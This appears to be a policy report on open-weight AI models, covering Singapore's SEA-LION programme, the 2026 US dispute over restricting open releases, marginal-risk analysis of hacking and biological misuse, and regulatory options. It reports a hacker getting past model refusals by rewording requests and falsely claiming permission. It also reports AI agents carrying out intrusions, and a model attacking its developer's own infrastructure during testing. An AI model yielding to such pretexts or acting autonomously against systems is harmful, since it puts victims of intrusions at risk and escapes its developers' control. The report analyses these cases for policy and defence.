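Singapore has two documented cases of public bodies using open models. A national programme adapts the models, and a financial regulator builds on the results. AI Singapore develops SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages. It is part of a national programme worth 70 million Singapore dollars, according to Tan (2025) in *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025*.

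TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (November 2025) reported that AI Singapore had built the newest version of its model on Qwen3-32B, which already covered 119 languages and dialects. Alibaba trained the base model on another 100 billion tokens in Southeast Asian languages, while AI Singapore contributed regional data and ran the evaluation. The resulting model ranked first on a test of those languages among open models with fewer than 200 billion weights. Because AI Singapore evaluated a model it helped build, there is reason to want an outside test as well.

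The headline exaggerates the switch. GovInsider's *What Singapore's SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI* reports that SEA-LION has versions built on four families of base models, including Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Qwen. IMDA, the government body responsible for digital development, says in *National Multimodal LLM Programme* that SEA-LION builds on leading open models to inherit their strengths while improving their coverage of the region's languages.

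AI Singapore's model card from May 2026 also shows what adopters still have to do. The Qwen version needs about 51 gigabytes of memory, so it fits on one specialised chip, and other offices can host it cheaply if they have enough users. But AI Singapore warns that the model "has not been aligned for safety" and tells users to add their own protections, which a ministry would need to do before using it in a public chatbot.

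Singapore's digital ministry told a member of parliament that the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, has built applications with the programme's models (MDDI, 2026). The programme includes both the SEA-LION and MERaLiON model families, and the ministry did not say which the regulator had chosen. AI Singapore's *SEA-LION Inspires Community to Build AI Solutions That Solve Real-World Challenges* lists the National Institute of Education among SEA-LION's users.

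When the member of parliament asked how the government measures the programme's success, MDDI named users, partners and the skills that local engineers had gained, but gave no figures for time saved, errors or cost. Singapore has shown that public bodies can adapt and use open models, but not yet how much they gain from it. Other governments could cheaply copy AI Singapore's practice of keeping its own regional data and language tests, which lets it compare each new base model with the last and move to a better one without starting again.

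## The case for and against releasing powerful models openly

Public agencies can adopt open-weight models only while developers keep publishing them, and in July 2026 American technology companies argued publicly over whether the US government should restrict their publication. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traces the dispute to Moonshot's Kimi K3, which nearly matched the best American models at a fraction of their price. The Trump administration was considering measures that included sanctions on Chinese developers, some of whom it suspected of improper distillation (training one model on another's output).

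Many companies responded by signing an open letter dated 24 July, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reported 235 signers by 2 August, including Nvidia and Amazon. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), Google and OpenAI signed over the first weekend, leaving Anthropic as the only frontier developer that declined to sign.

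The list of names is poor evidence of who is right, because most of these companies profit from the position they took. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers, and Anthropic sells access to closed models. Google and OpenAI also depend on closed models, so their signatures are more surprising, though both publish smaller open-weight models.

### The case for openness

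The signers note that open-source software now supports most of the internet, and they expect open weights to play a similar role in AI. Start-ups, universities and public bodies could build on an advanced model without training their own. Customers could change suppliers without losing what they had built, and competition would push prices down.

They also make a safety argument. They accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" once developers lose control of them, but they argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates "a small number of single points of failure". For example, that summer, after a dispute over a security flaw, US export controls forced Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks, Axios reported. A business with its own copy of an open-weight model could have kept working.

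For other supporters, the main issue is power. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, told MIT Technology Review that preventing a mass concentration of power was the clearest argument for open models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026). *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) explains that the developer of a closed model alone decides what it will and won't do for everyone who uses it, while anyone who holds a model's weights can make a different choice.

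Open weights may spread power less widely than this suggests. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that open weights will reduce concentration among chip makers and cloud companies, and a laboratory that downloads Kimi K3 still needs dozens of specialised chips to run it. Open weights can also create single points of failure of their own. A flaw in a popular base model such as Qwen could persist in thousands of models built from it, and no central provider could fix them all.

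*Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, calls new policy that holds back American open-weight developers the "greatest single potential threat" to that leadership. Brookings argues that people abroad will adopt the best models they can get, so if the best open ones are American, the world will build on American technology. It also expects open weights to lead to more useful products, because the developer of a closed model will build only a limited number of tools around it, while anyone can build tools around an open one. And a model that runs inside a car or a rescue drone doesn't have to wait for a distant server or stop when the connection drops.

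### The case for limits

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered the letter on 27 July. He said the company had never advocated a ban, and he called open models without dangerous abilities "a public good". He agreed that open weights widen access and give customers more control. His objection concerns the most capable models, because "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn".

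Developers cannot recall a model's weights once they have published them. A developer that withholds a harmless model can release it a few months later, having lost some sales and goodwill, but one that publishes a dangerous model cannot correct the mistake. Textbooks and hacking tools can't be recalled either, and few people would ban those. Irreversibility is therefore a strong argument against release only when the possible harm is very large and testing has not ruled it out.

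A developer's safeguards are little help after release, since users can train them away. Travis Lanham of the security company Armadin told Axios that an attacker who runs a model locally can "operate with zero visibility to any provider or defender" (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, an article on GLM-5.2).

Attackers also don't each need the skill to remove the safeguards. A security company's blog post, *Agentic attacks can now be done at the price of a laptop*, describes one capable person who trains a model for break-ins and uploads it for everyone else, and warns that "It only has to happen once." If that is right, the worst open model matters more than the average one. Suppose 20 powerful models come out in a year and each independently has a 5 percent chance of proving seriously dangerous. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 percent.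 The 5 percent is invented, but the calculation shows why a good record over the first dozen releases is only limited reassurance.

Amodei also disputes the signers' belief that broad access helps defenders. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely, and he worries most about biology. A sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly weaponise a virus with easily obtained materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case.

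### Release by default, with exceptions

A middle course would let developers publish a model's weights freely unless tests show that it exceeds a set level of danger, in which case they would delay or withhold the weights. Amodei proposes something similar. He wants mandatory tests of hacking, biology and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Weaker models from start-ups and universities would be exempt. He wrote that whether open models add risk "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance".

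The letter's signers are closer to Amodei's position than the dispute suggests, but the two sides could still disagree over the letter's call for "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms". If a laboratory test can demonstrate harm, they want similar things. But if only an actual attack counts, the protections would come after people had copied the weights.

Some Chinese developers already follow a version of the middle course. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, describes MiniMax's new 2.7-trillion-weight model, M4. MiniMax said that in its own tests the model broke published encryption schemes that had no known breaks, and attacked the company's own infrastructure. The company restricted some abilities in the public version and plans to offer them to a limited number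 of Chinese research institutions. DeepSeek has also announced stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models.

Global Times has an interest in making Chinese companies look responsible, so outsiders need to test what MiniMax removed. The restriction achieves little if fine-tuning can cheaply restore the missing abilities. If the restriction works, it creates a different problem, because Chinese institutions will have a defensive tool that hospitals and software makers elsewhere do not.

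Officials also have to choose the level of danger at which to block a release. A level that is too low will block useful models on weak evidence, and one that is too high will never apply. Wherever they set it, they need a method for judging how much danger a release adds.

### Marginal risk in six steps

Kapoor and colleagues proposed such a method in 2024, borrowing from the way security engineers analyse threats. The group included staff of Meta, Hugging Face and other organisations that publish open models or support them, as well as university researchers. The method itself doesn't favour either side. It has six steps:

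1. Name the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without them.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, compared with older tools or with closed models.
5. Judge how easily defenders could adapt to the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The group checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. Researchers had often disagreed because they were examining different steps. For example, one might show that a model gives accurate information about dangerous viruses, and another might reply that the same information was already online.

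The method produces different results for different harms. In 2024 the group rated the added risk of fake sexual images as considerable, because people could fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person and run it on a phone, and such images had already harmed people. It rated the added risk from automated searches for software flaws as low.

Kapoor and colleagues list several limits of the method. It doesn't weigh a release's benefits against its risks, or count what people lose when a developer withholds a model. It covers only threats that somebody has thought of.

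### Applying the steps to a hacking model

GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, is a good candidate for the method. The threat could be a criminal of modest skill who wants to break into ordinary companies. A spy agency would be a different case because it already has expert staff and its own tools.

The risk is already high, and closed models contribute to it. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes an investigation by the security firm OALABS into a hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with help from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The hacker was careless enough to edit a résumé on a computer used for the attacks. Many of the prompts were vague, and Claude filled in the technical steps. In more than 1,000 sessions, the two models objected only ten times, and each time the hacker got past the objection by rewording the request and claiming to have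 permission.

Existing defences include software updates, several layers of protection inside a network, and rewards for people who report flaws. Developers of closed models can also suspend an account, but that defence did not stop the hacker in Uren's example.

The added risk therefore depends on what you compare GLM-5.3 with. A criminal could already get much of the same help with routine break-ins from a closed service, so a downloadable model adds fairly little there. It adds more for building new attack programs, because GLM-5.3 came close on Anthropic's test to Mythos Preview, which the public never had. A single rating of "low" or "high" for all hacking would hide this difference.

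Records of real crime do not yet show a large effect from open-weight models. The security company Palo Alto Networks found the files of a Chinese-speaking hacker who went after more than 460 targets in 2026, partly with an agent built on DeepSeek. The agent chose targets, downloaded public attack programs and tried them without further instructions, but it failed to break into any system. The confirmed damage, which included data stolen from three organisations, came from the hacker's manual work. However, the agent's attacks failed only narrowly, and less carefully configured systems would have been vulnerable.

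DeepSeek publishes its weights, but this hacker used the company's own online service. DeepSeek could in principle have monitored the requests and closed the account, so the case offers little evidence about the danger of downloadable weights. It does suggest that safeguards affect attackers' choices. OpenAI confirmed that its systems had refused requests and disabled an account it believed was linked to the campaign. Palo Alto Networks thinks the hacker settled on DeepSeek because it was the most permissive option.

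Criminals are interested in open models. A security consultant told Axios that soon after GLM-5.2 came out, users of Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get past its refusals. But the consultant also said that much of the AI-written malware in circulation was not very good. In July, Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) quoted an analyst who said hackers were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT, because open models required more expertise and computing power. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) cited a New York Times report that Boko Haram militants in Nigeria also used mostly closed AI.

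Careless owners of open models also give criminals a chance to misuse them. The security companies SentinelOne and Censys studied thousands of open-model installations over 293 days, according to *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn*, a Reuters report carried by Aaj TV. They warned that criminals could take over the computers running these models and use the models for spam or disinformation. The evidence shows that such misuse is possible but doesn't measure how often it happens.

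All these observations probably understate the use of self-hosted models, because such models leave no records with their developers. Palo Alto Networks could examine the hacker's operation only because the AI agent had accidentally put the files on the open internet.

### How Hugging Face used GLM-5.2

The fifth step is to ask how easily defenders can adapt. The best-documented example is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous AI system got in through a malicious dataset, collected passwords and moved between several groups of servers over a weekend, leaving a log of more than 17,000 events.

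The company's staff first gave the log to leading closed models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face's own servers and reconstructed the attack in hours, which they would normally expect to take days. The attacker's data and the stolen passwords also stayed inside the company.

Fortune (2026) later reported that Anthropic's Opus and Fable were the models that had refused much of the work. The models that carried out the intrusion were OpenAI's, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one the company had not yet released.

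Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so it had reason to publicise the story, but its conclusion was moderate. It wrote that the episode "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advised defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an incident. SANS, a security training organisation, gives the same advice and says that an exception process is no substitute for a tested fallback model.

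Closed developers could remove part of this advantage by approving trusted investigators in advance, but they could not as easily match the privacy of a self-hosted model. The benefit also did not depend on the newest weights being public. GLM-5.2 was a month old and well behind the best closed models at hacking, yet it was good enough to read the log. A rule that delayed only the most dangerous models might have preserved this benefit.

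The last step is to state the assumptions. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would still have better access to the best tools than attackers, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. Anthropic's early access programme for defenders supports the first assumption, while Hugging Face's experience counts against it. The second remains uncertain, especially for small organisations that are slow to install fixes.

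### Applying the steps to biological misuse

In biology, governments worry most about a person or small group without laboratory training trying to make a dangerous virus. A trained virologist needs less help, but may also get more out of a model by recognising its mistakes.

Much of the information needed to make a biological weapon is already public. Kapoor and colleagues cited two early studies in which language models did not give people significantly better access to this information than the internet did. Making a weapon also takes practical laboratory skill, and existing defences include controls on dangerous materials and screening of DNA orders.

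*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how far AI makes up for a lack of that skill. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but not AI. The other 77 could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, each participant had up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory.

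The participants worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. The three central tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Staff gave the participants goals but no instructions, and the people judging the results did not know who had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8 percent, compared with 55.3 percent), but chance could plausibly explain that difference. The AI group also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 procedural steps that the researchers tracked.

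Participants had trouble getting correct answers about DNA assembly, where the models often gave wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. This helps reconcile the trial with UK AISI's finding that AI greatly improved non-experts' written procedures. A video can show a beginner the hand movements that keep cells free of contamination, which a text can only describe.

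So few people finished that the main result is weak evidence in either direction. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Their later analysis, which combined all the tasks, estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range, from 0.74 to 2.62, is compatible with a slight hindrance or a substantial benefit.

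The age of the models is the bigger limitation for decisions in late 2026. Participants mostly used systems such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. DeepSeek V4 Pro roughly matched GPT-5 in CAISI's tests. If the biology skills of open-weight models improved as much as their general ability, the trial is a rough guide to what a beginner could have done with the open-weight models of early 2026. Kimi K3 and its successors are much stronger, and people have also become better at using AI.

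The laboratory conditions were easier than a real attacker's in some ways and harder in others. Participants had free equipment and materials, and did not have to join the steps into one complete project. But a real attacker could spend longer than eight weeks, get help from other people or use specialised biology software. Hong and colleagues warn against using the trial to estimate the worst case.

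Biology and hacking differ most in defence, because a vaccine takes far longer to develop than a software fix. So a small added risk in biology may justify more caution than a larger one in hacking. On current evidence, the added risk from beginners using mid-2025 models was probably modest. Nobody has published a comparable trial of the models available now.

### Whether restraint hands the field to others

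Even people who accept that some models are too dangerous to publish may doubt that one country can do much about it. Hedlin warns that if the United States neglects open models, China will control the global ecosystem around them. Uren calls the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and would rather governments improve the security of their own systems and those of private companies.

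Brookings and Amodei both oppose banning American companies from using Chinese models. Brookings compares the ban to American tariffs on Chinese electric cars. It blames those tariffs for higher prices and less choice in the United States, while Chinese carmakers came to dominate markets elsewhere. Amodei argues that criminals would ignore the ban because they are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

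The other policy is to stop American developers from publishing their most powerful models. The fear of losing the lead is more relevant to this policy, but Chinese developers already publish most of the best open-weight models, so the United States has no lead in them to lose. The policy could still make it harder for the country to catch up, and it could leave users in other countries dependent on Beijing's decisions. In July, Chinese officials discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026).

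Those talks weaken the assumption that China will publish everything regardless of what other countries do. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) notes that President Xi's speech that month called for openness first and "security and controllability" second. Webster thinks the government wants both but has not decided how to balance them. Decisions by Z.ai, MiniMax and DeepSeek to delay or restrict releases also weaken the assumption.

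Supporters of limits hope that leading developers can set a norm that others will follow. The Chinese examples show that restraint is possible outside the United States, but they don't show that American restraint caused it. MiniMax acted after its model attacked the company's own systems. Beijing's talks were partly a response to American models such as Mythos, but officials there were concerned with national security and control of the technology, which is different from protecting foreigners from misuse.

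Even without a common norm, restraint by some developers could reduce the risk. In the earlier example, 20 releases with a 5 percent chance each gave a 64 percent chance of at least one dangerous model. If half the developers held back, the chance over the year would fall to about 40 percent. This assumes that the remaining developers don't publish more to fill the gap, which they might. The calculation also leaves out the value of the useful models that people would lose.

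Delaying a model's release is useful in itself if defenders use the time. A two-month delay may let software makers fix serious flaws, unless a rival releases an equally capable model sooner. Two months would make little difference to vaccine development. The case for delay is therefore stronger for hacking risks than for biological ones, where the more relevant choice may be whether to release a model with dangerous abilities at all.

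### Disagreements about facts and about values

Several of these disputes are about facts, and better evidence could change minds.

| Question | Finding that would favour limits | Finding that would favour openness |
|---|---|---|
| Do open hacking models help attackers more than defenders? | Investigators trace several serious attacks to self-hosted models and show that closed services would have blocked the work | After strong releases, flaws get fixed faster and break-ins do not rise, even at small organisations |
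| Do current models help beginners make viruses? | In a larger trial, people with AI complete the work much more often | The same trial rules out all but a small improvement |
| Can safeguards survive release? | Outside testers keep removing them cheaply | Safeguards withstand skilled outside attacks for a long time |
| Does restraint spread? | Foreign developers hold back comparable models | Foreign developers soon publish equivalents anyway |
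| Do open weights spread power? | Most users still depend on a few hosts and chip makers | Many organisations run and adapt models independently |

A better biology trial is feasible but would be expensive. If 6.6 percent of the internet group succeeded again, researchers would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. Easier tasks would reduce the number of people needed, but they would also be less like the real threat. Evidence on hacking will be harder to collect.

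Other disagreements would remain even with perfect evidence. Two people could agree that releasing a model has a one in a thousand chance of contributing to a catastrophe and will almost certainly help millions of businesses and researchers. One might release it because of those benefits, while the other might refuse because the people who would suffer most never agreed to the risk. They could also disagree about whether it is worse for a few companies to control a powerful technology or for many people to have the means to misuse it.

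Support for national leadership also depends partly on values. Brookings treats American leadership as a goal in itself, but an official in Brasília or Nairobi may not share that goal and might welcome open weights from any country as protection against both American and Chinese suppliers.

Amodei has committed to letting test results determine whether open models add risk, so his critics can hold him to that. The letter's signers also asked for rigorous evaluation. But in July, neither Amodei nor the signers specified a test result bad enough to justify keeping a model's weights private.

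## What governments can do about open releases

A government that thinks a new model is dangerous can ask to test it before release, restrict its export, ban its use or pay for a safer alternative. These measures apply to different people and cost different amounts, but they differ most in when governments can use them. Before release, officials can contact the one developer that holds the weights. A month later, thousands of people may have copies, and officials can easily reach only those who depend on a visible business, such as a hosting company.

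### Testing before release

The United States has a voluntary system for testing AI models before release, but it exempts open-weight models from American companies. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 called for developers to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Officials described the finished framework to AI companies on 4 August. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reported that the framework covers closed American models whose benchmark scores show state-of-the-art hacking skills.

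Companies may refuse the review, but executives said skipping it would be risky, especially if a safety problem came to light later. The framework will probably affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while SpaceX and Meta might not have to take part. Ramkumar's sources also thought developers and officials could disagree about which models count as state of the art.

The exemption may not last. Mitchell's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reported that officials told the companies at the same meeting that they were considering adding open-weight models to the framework. On 13 August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) relayed a report that the White House was preparing to add powerful open-weight models. Outsiders have been unable to check whether it did, because the framework has not been made public. CBS News'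 *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September, and The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about it.

Officials have defended the secrecy on national security grounds. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works. Secrecy would be a particular problem for open-weight developers. A developer has to decide once, before publication, whether its model is safe enough, and it cannot do that well without knowing which result would worry the government.

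Thirty days would be about enough time to test an open-weight model. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 31 days after Z.ai announced the model, and its assessment of GLM-5.3 after 34 days. If a closed model does badly in testing, its developer can add a filter and still release it, but the developer of an open-weight model would have to retrain it or keep the weights private. Testers would also have to fine-tune a copy of the open-weight model to be as dangerous as possible, which takes longer than testing only the unmodified model.

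The larger weakness is that the best open-weight models are mostly Chinese. Moonshot has little reason to give an unreleased model to an American agency, so extending the framework would mostly affect American releases such as Amazon's Ergo. It would delay those releases by up to a month while Chinese competitors faced no such delay, which is a reason to keep the review short and limit it to the few most capable models.

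*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a review of rules in the European Union, the United States, China and Britain, found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when or how developers should release advanced models openly. It proposes tiers of openness based on a rigorous risk assessment. With tiers, officials could respond to a worrying test by recommending something between full release and none, such as access for vetted researchers.

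### European rules

The EU's AI Act legally binds developers anywhere in the world who put a general-purpose model on the European market. The European Commission counts uploading weights to a public site as doing so. All these developers must have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data.

Open-weight developers are also exempt from writing technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, and those outside the EU don't have to appoint a representative there. To qualify, a developer has to publish the weights along with information about the model's design and use, and its licence has to let people use, change and redistribute the model freely. The MIT licence qualifies. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 exclude licences that require a separate commercial agreement for some uses, so Moonshot's terms for Kimi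 K3 probably don't qualify.

These exemptions end when a model poses "systemic risk", which the act presumes once training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb gives the total:

training operations ≈ 6 × weights used per token × training tokens

Kimi K3 uses 104 billion weights for each token, so it would reach the compute threshold after about 16 trillion tokens of training. Moonshot trained the much smaller Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, so Kimi K3 is probably above the threshold. Qwen3.8-27B is probably below it, since it would need about 62 trillion tokens to reach it.

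A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, so the Commission could hear about a model well before its release. The developer must then test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, though this last duty means little once the weights are public. A developer can argue that its model is harmless despite its size, and the Commission can add smaller models that it considers dangerous. Developers do not need the Commission's approval before releasing a model.

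Computing power is easy to measure but only roughly indicates how dangerous a model is. Small biological design tools fall far below the threshold, and so do most modified models. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Someone who removes the safeguards for a few hundred dollars uses far less than that.

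Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Anthropic or OpenAI could obey by switching off a service in Europe, but Z.ai could only delete its own upload of GLM-5.3, not the copies others have downloaded.

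The fine is therefore the main threat to an open-weight developer, and it works best against a company with European customers or assets. Developers that put a model on the market before 2 August 2025, as DeepSeek did with R1, have until August 2027 to comply.

The main drawback for Europe is that some developers may keep their models out of the EU. A developer can exclude the EU in its licence. If a European company builds the model into a product anyway, the guidelines treat that company as the responsible developer. That would deter careful businesses from using the model, but not criminals.

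### Export controls

Export controls can act within hours on a closed model. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic switched the models off for everyone because it could not check every user's nationality in real time. The government later lifted the controls.

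The order worked quickly because Anthropic could shut off access to the models. It was also crude, since American customers lost access along with foreign ones. If Anthropic had published the weights in May, the same order would not have affected people who already had copies.

Khawam concludes that export controls can still reduce the risks of open weights, "but only at the right chokepoints". The few candidates are the chips that developers train on, the weights before anyone publishes them, and foreign developers' dealings with domestic companies.

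Chips are the earliest of these points. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes an American rule that took effect on 19 November. Data centres now need a licence to use advanced American-controlled chips if they provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. The rule closes a gap in earlier controls, which focused on chip shipments. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters story, chip controls have helped keep American companies ahead, though Chinese developers are finding ways around them.

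Chip controls slow a whole industry, so they delay useful models as well as dangerous ones. They also do nothing about models that already exist. Years of these controls did not stop Moonshot from coming close to the best closed models with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Export controls on model weights have so far excluded open models. A Biden administration rule of January 2025 covered the weights of certain advanced closed models but not published weights, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains. The Trump administration began to rescind the rule that May. The exclusion followed a general principle of American export law, which mostly does not restrict published information. To stop a dangerous release, a government would have to require a licence for the first upload.

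An article in Just Security argues that export controls on open models would end open access, because developers would have to check the identity of everyone who downloads them, and would do little about misuse within the United States. Both objections are strong against a rule for all open models but weaker against a licence for the few that fail a safety test. The licence would be meant to prevent open access to those models, and if they were never published, criminals in the United States could not download them either.

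The US Commerce Department also considered adding several Chinese developers to its Entity List in 2025, according to a SiliconANGLE report citing Axios. Americans need a licence to supply the foreign organisations on this list. SiliconANGLE says the listing would have effectively barred American companies from using the developers' models, but the legal route is less direct, because the list restricts what Americans send to a company, and downloading weights means receiving them. Companies might still stop using the models out of caution.

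Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has since raised the possibility of sanctions. An article in Lawfare describes an earlier proposal by Khawam to escalate through listings, sanctions and criminal prosecutions against Chinese companies that train on American models' output. According to the article, such penalties restrict what Chinese developers can obtain but do not change their incentives. During this debate, Chinese cities were competing to subsidise their developers, for example with vouchers for computing power.

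### Bans on downloading, hosting and commercial use

In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. The answer depends on which activity the government bans and on the model's size.

A ban on downloading would apply to everyone and be very hard to enforce. A compressed copy of Qwen3.8-27B is the size of a few films, so people can share it on a memory stick or through BitTorrent. Police would have to search private computers to find it. Meta could not stop even the first LLaMA from spreading, though it never meant to publish it.

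A ban on hosting is more practical. MacCarthy disputes the common claim that criminals would easily get a banned model. They would have to download it from a site such as Hugging Face or run it on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law can reach all of these companies. He compares the ban to gun control, which he thinks has improved public safety around the world even though some criminals still have guns.

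MacCarthy is mostly right about the largest models but mostly wrong about small ones. Few criminals own the dozens of specialised chips that Kimi K3 needs, so cutting them off from American cloud companies would be a real obstacle. But anybody with a good laptop can run Qwen3.8-27B without renting anything. Even for large models, the ban would apply only in the United States, and China has its own cloud companies and its own equivalent of Hugging Face, called ModelScope.

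Hosting sites would also have trouble recognising banned models. They could block exact copies by comparing cryptographic hashes, but changing a single weight changes the hash. To catch altered copies, a site would have to compare the weights, and somebody would have to decide how much of the banned model a new one may contain. For a model family with as many descendants as Qwen, this would be an enormous job, and the ban would affect thousands of harmless projects.

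A ban on commercial use is the easiest to enforce, because companies have lawyers and auditors. According to Anthropic, reports in July 2026 suggested that some American officials were considering a ban on commercial use of Chinese models. Without an exception for security work, that ban would have stopped Hugging Face from using GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, to investigate a break-in at the company. Brookings warns that bans reduce the incentive to innovate and invite other countries to retaliate.

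Governments have so far tried only narrow measures. Several restrict what their own agencies may use. Others have acted against an app or online service. Italy's data protection authority did this with DeepSeek in January 2025, and the app then disappeared from Italian app stores, but DeepSeek's weights remained available to Italians.

In the United States, any rule that forbids publishing weights or requires a licence also raises a free-speech problem. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that a licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway. The nearest precedent is a 1990s case in which the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged rules that required a licence to publish encryption code. In 1999 a federal appeals panel agreed that such code was protected speech, but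 the court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the issue was settled. A court might well treat weights differently, because programmers read and discuss source code but nobody can read a trillion weights.

The protections might resemble those in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case in which the Supreme Court required the censor to decide quickly and, if it wanted to stop a film, to go to court and prove its case there. For model weights, this could mean a fixed deadline, such as 30 days, after which the developer may publish unless the government persuades a judge that the model is dangerous. The government would need test results that it was willing to show the judge. This would protect developers from a hostile or slow agency and give the public a better-documented decision.

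### Paying for open models

Public funding can influence a model before anyone trains it, which no test or ban can do. Its conditions bind only developers who want the money, so funding cannot stop a dangerous release, but it can give users a safer or better-documented alternative.

The U.S. Department of Energy (2026) started the Genesis Open Models Initiative on 7 August 2026 to produce open-weight models for science. The first, Genesis-Science-1, is a joint project with Arcee, an American company whose largest model has 400 billion weights. Genesis-Science-1 was still under development that month, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department wants to create science-specific AI models* (2026).

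The department asks universities, companies and its own national laboratories to contribute in two tracks. One collects scientific text, code and other data for the main training. The other collects expert demonstrations, practice tasks and tests for later stages. The first deadlines were 14 and 25 August, with new ones expected every three months. Applications go through five checks: scientific fit, rights and handling, readiness of experts and tests, technical integration, and final selection. Selected contributors then had two to three weeks to deliver, which is unusually short for a government programme.

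None of the five checks is specifically about misuse, although the models will cover biology. The department may check for misuse under another heading or before it publishes the weights. If it does, it should say so, because it is much harder for an attacker to restore data left out of training than to remove refusals. The announcement also gives no budget, so outsiders cannot yet compare the cost with the results.

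Switzerland has already built a public model. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, developed Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it in September 2025 in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. They trained it on about 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages and left out websites whose owners had objected to AI training. They also published the training data and code, so other researchers can check what went into the model. By the rule of thumb above, training the larger version took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, just under two-thirds of the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

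Apertus also shows the usual weakness of public models. At its release it was well behind the best open-weight models at mathematics and programming, and the largest models have since grown to 40 times its size. A public model can be useful for Swiss German or for research on training data without matching them, but it will not draw many programmers away from Kimi or GLM.

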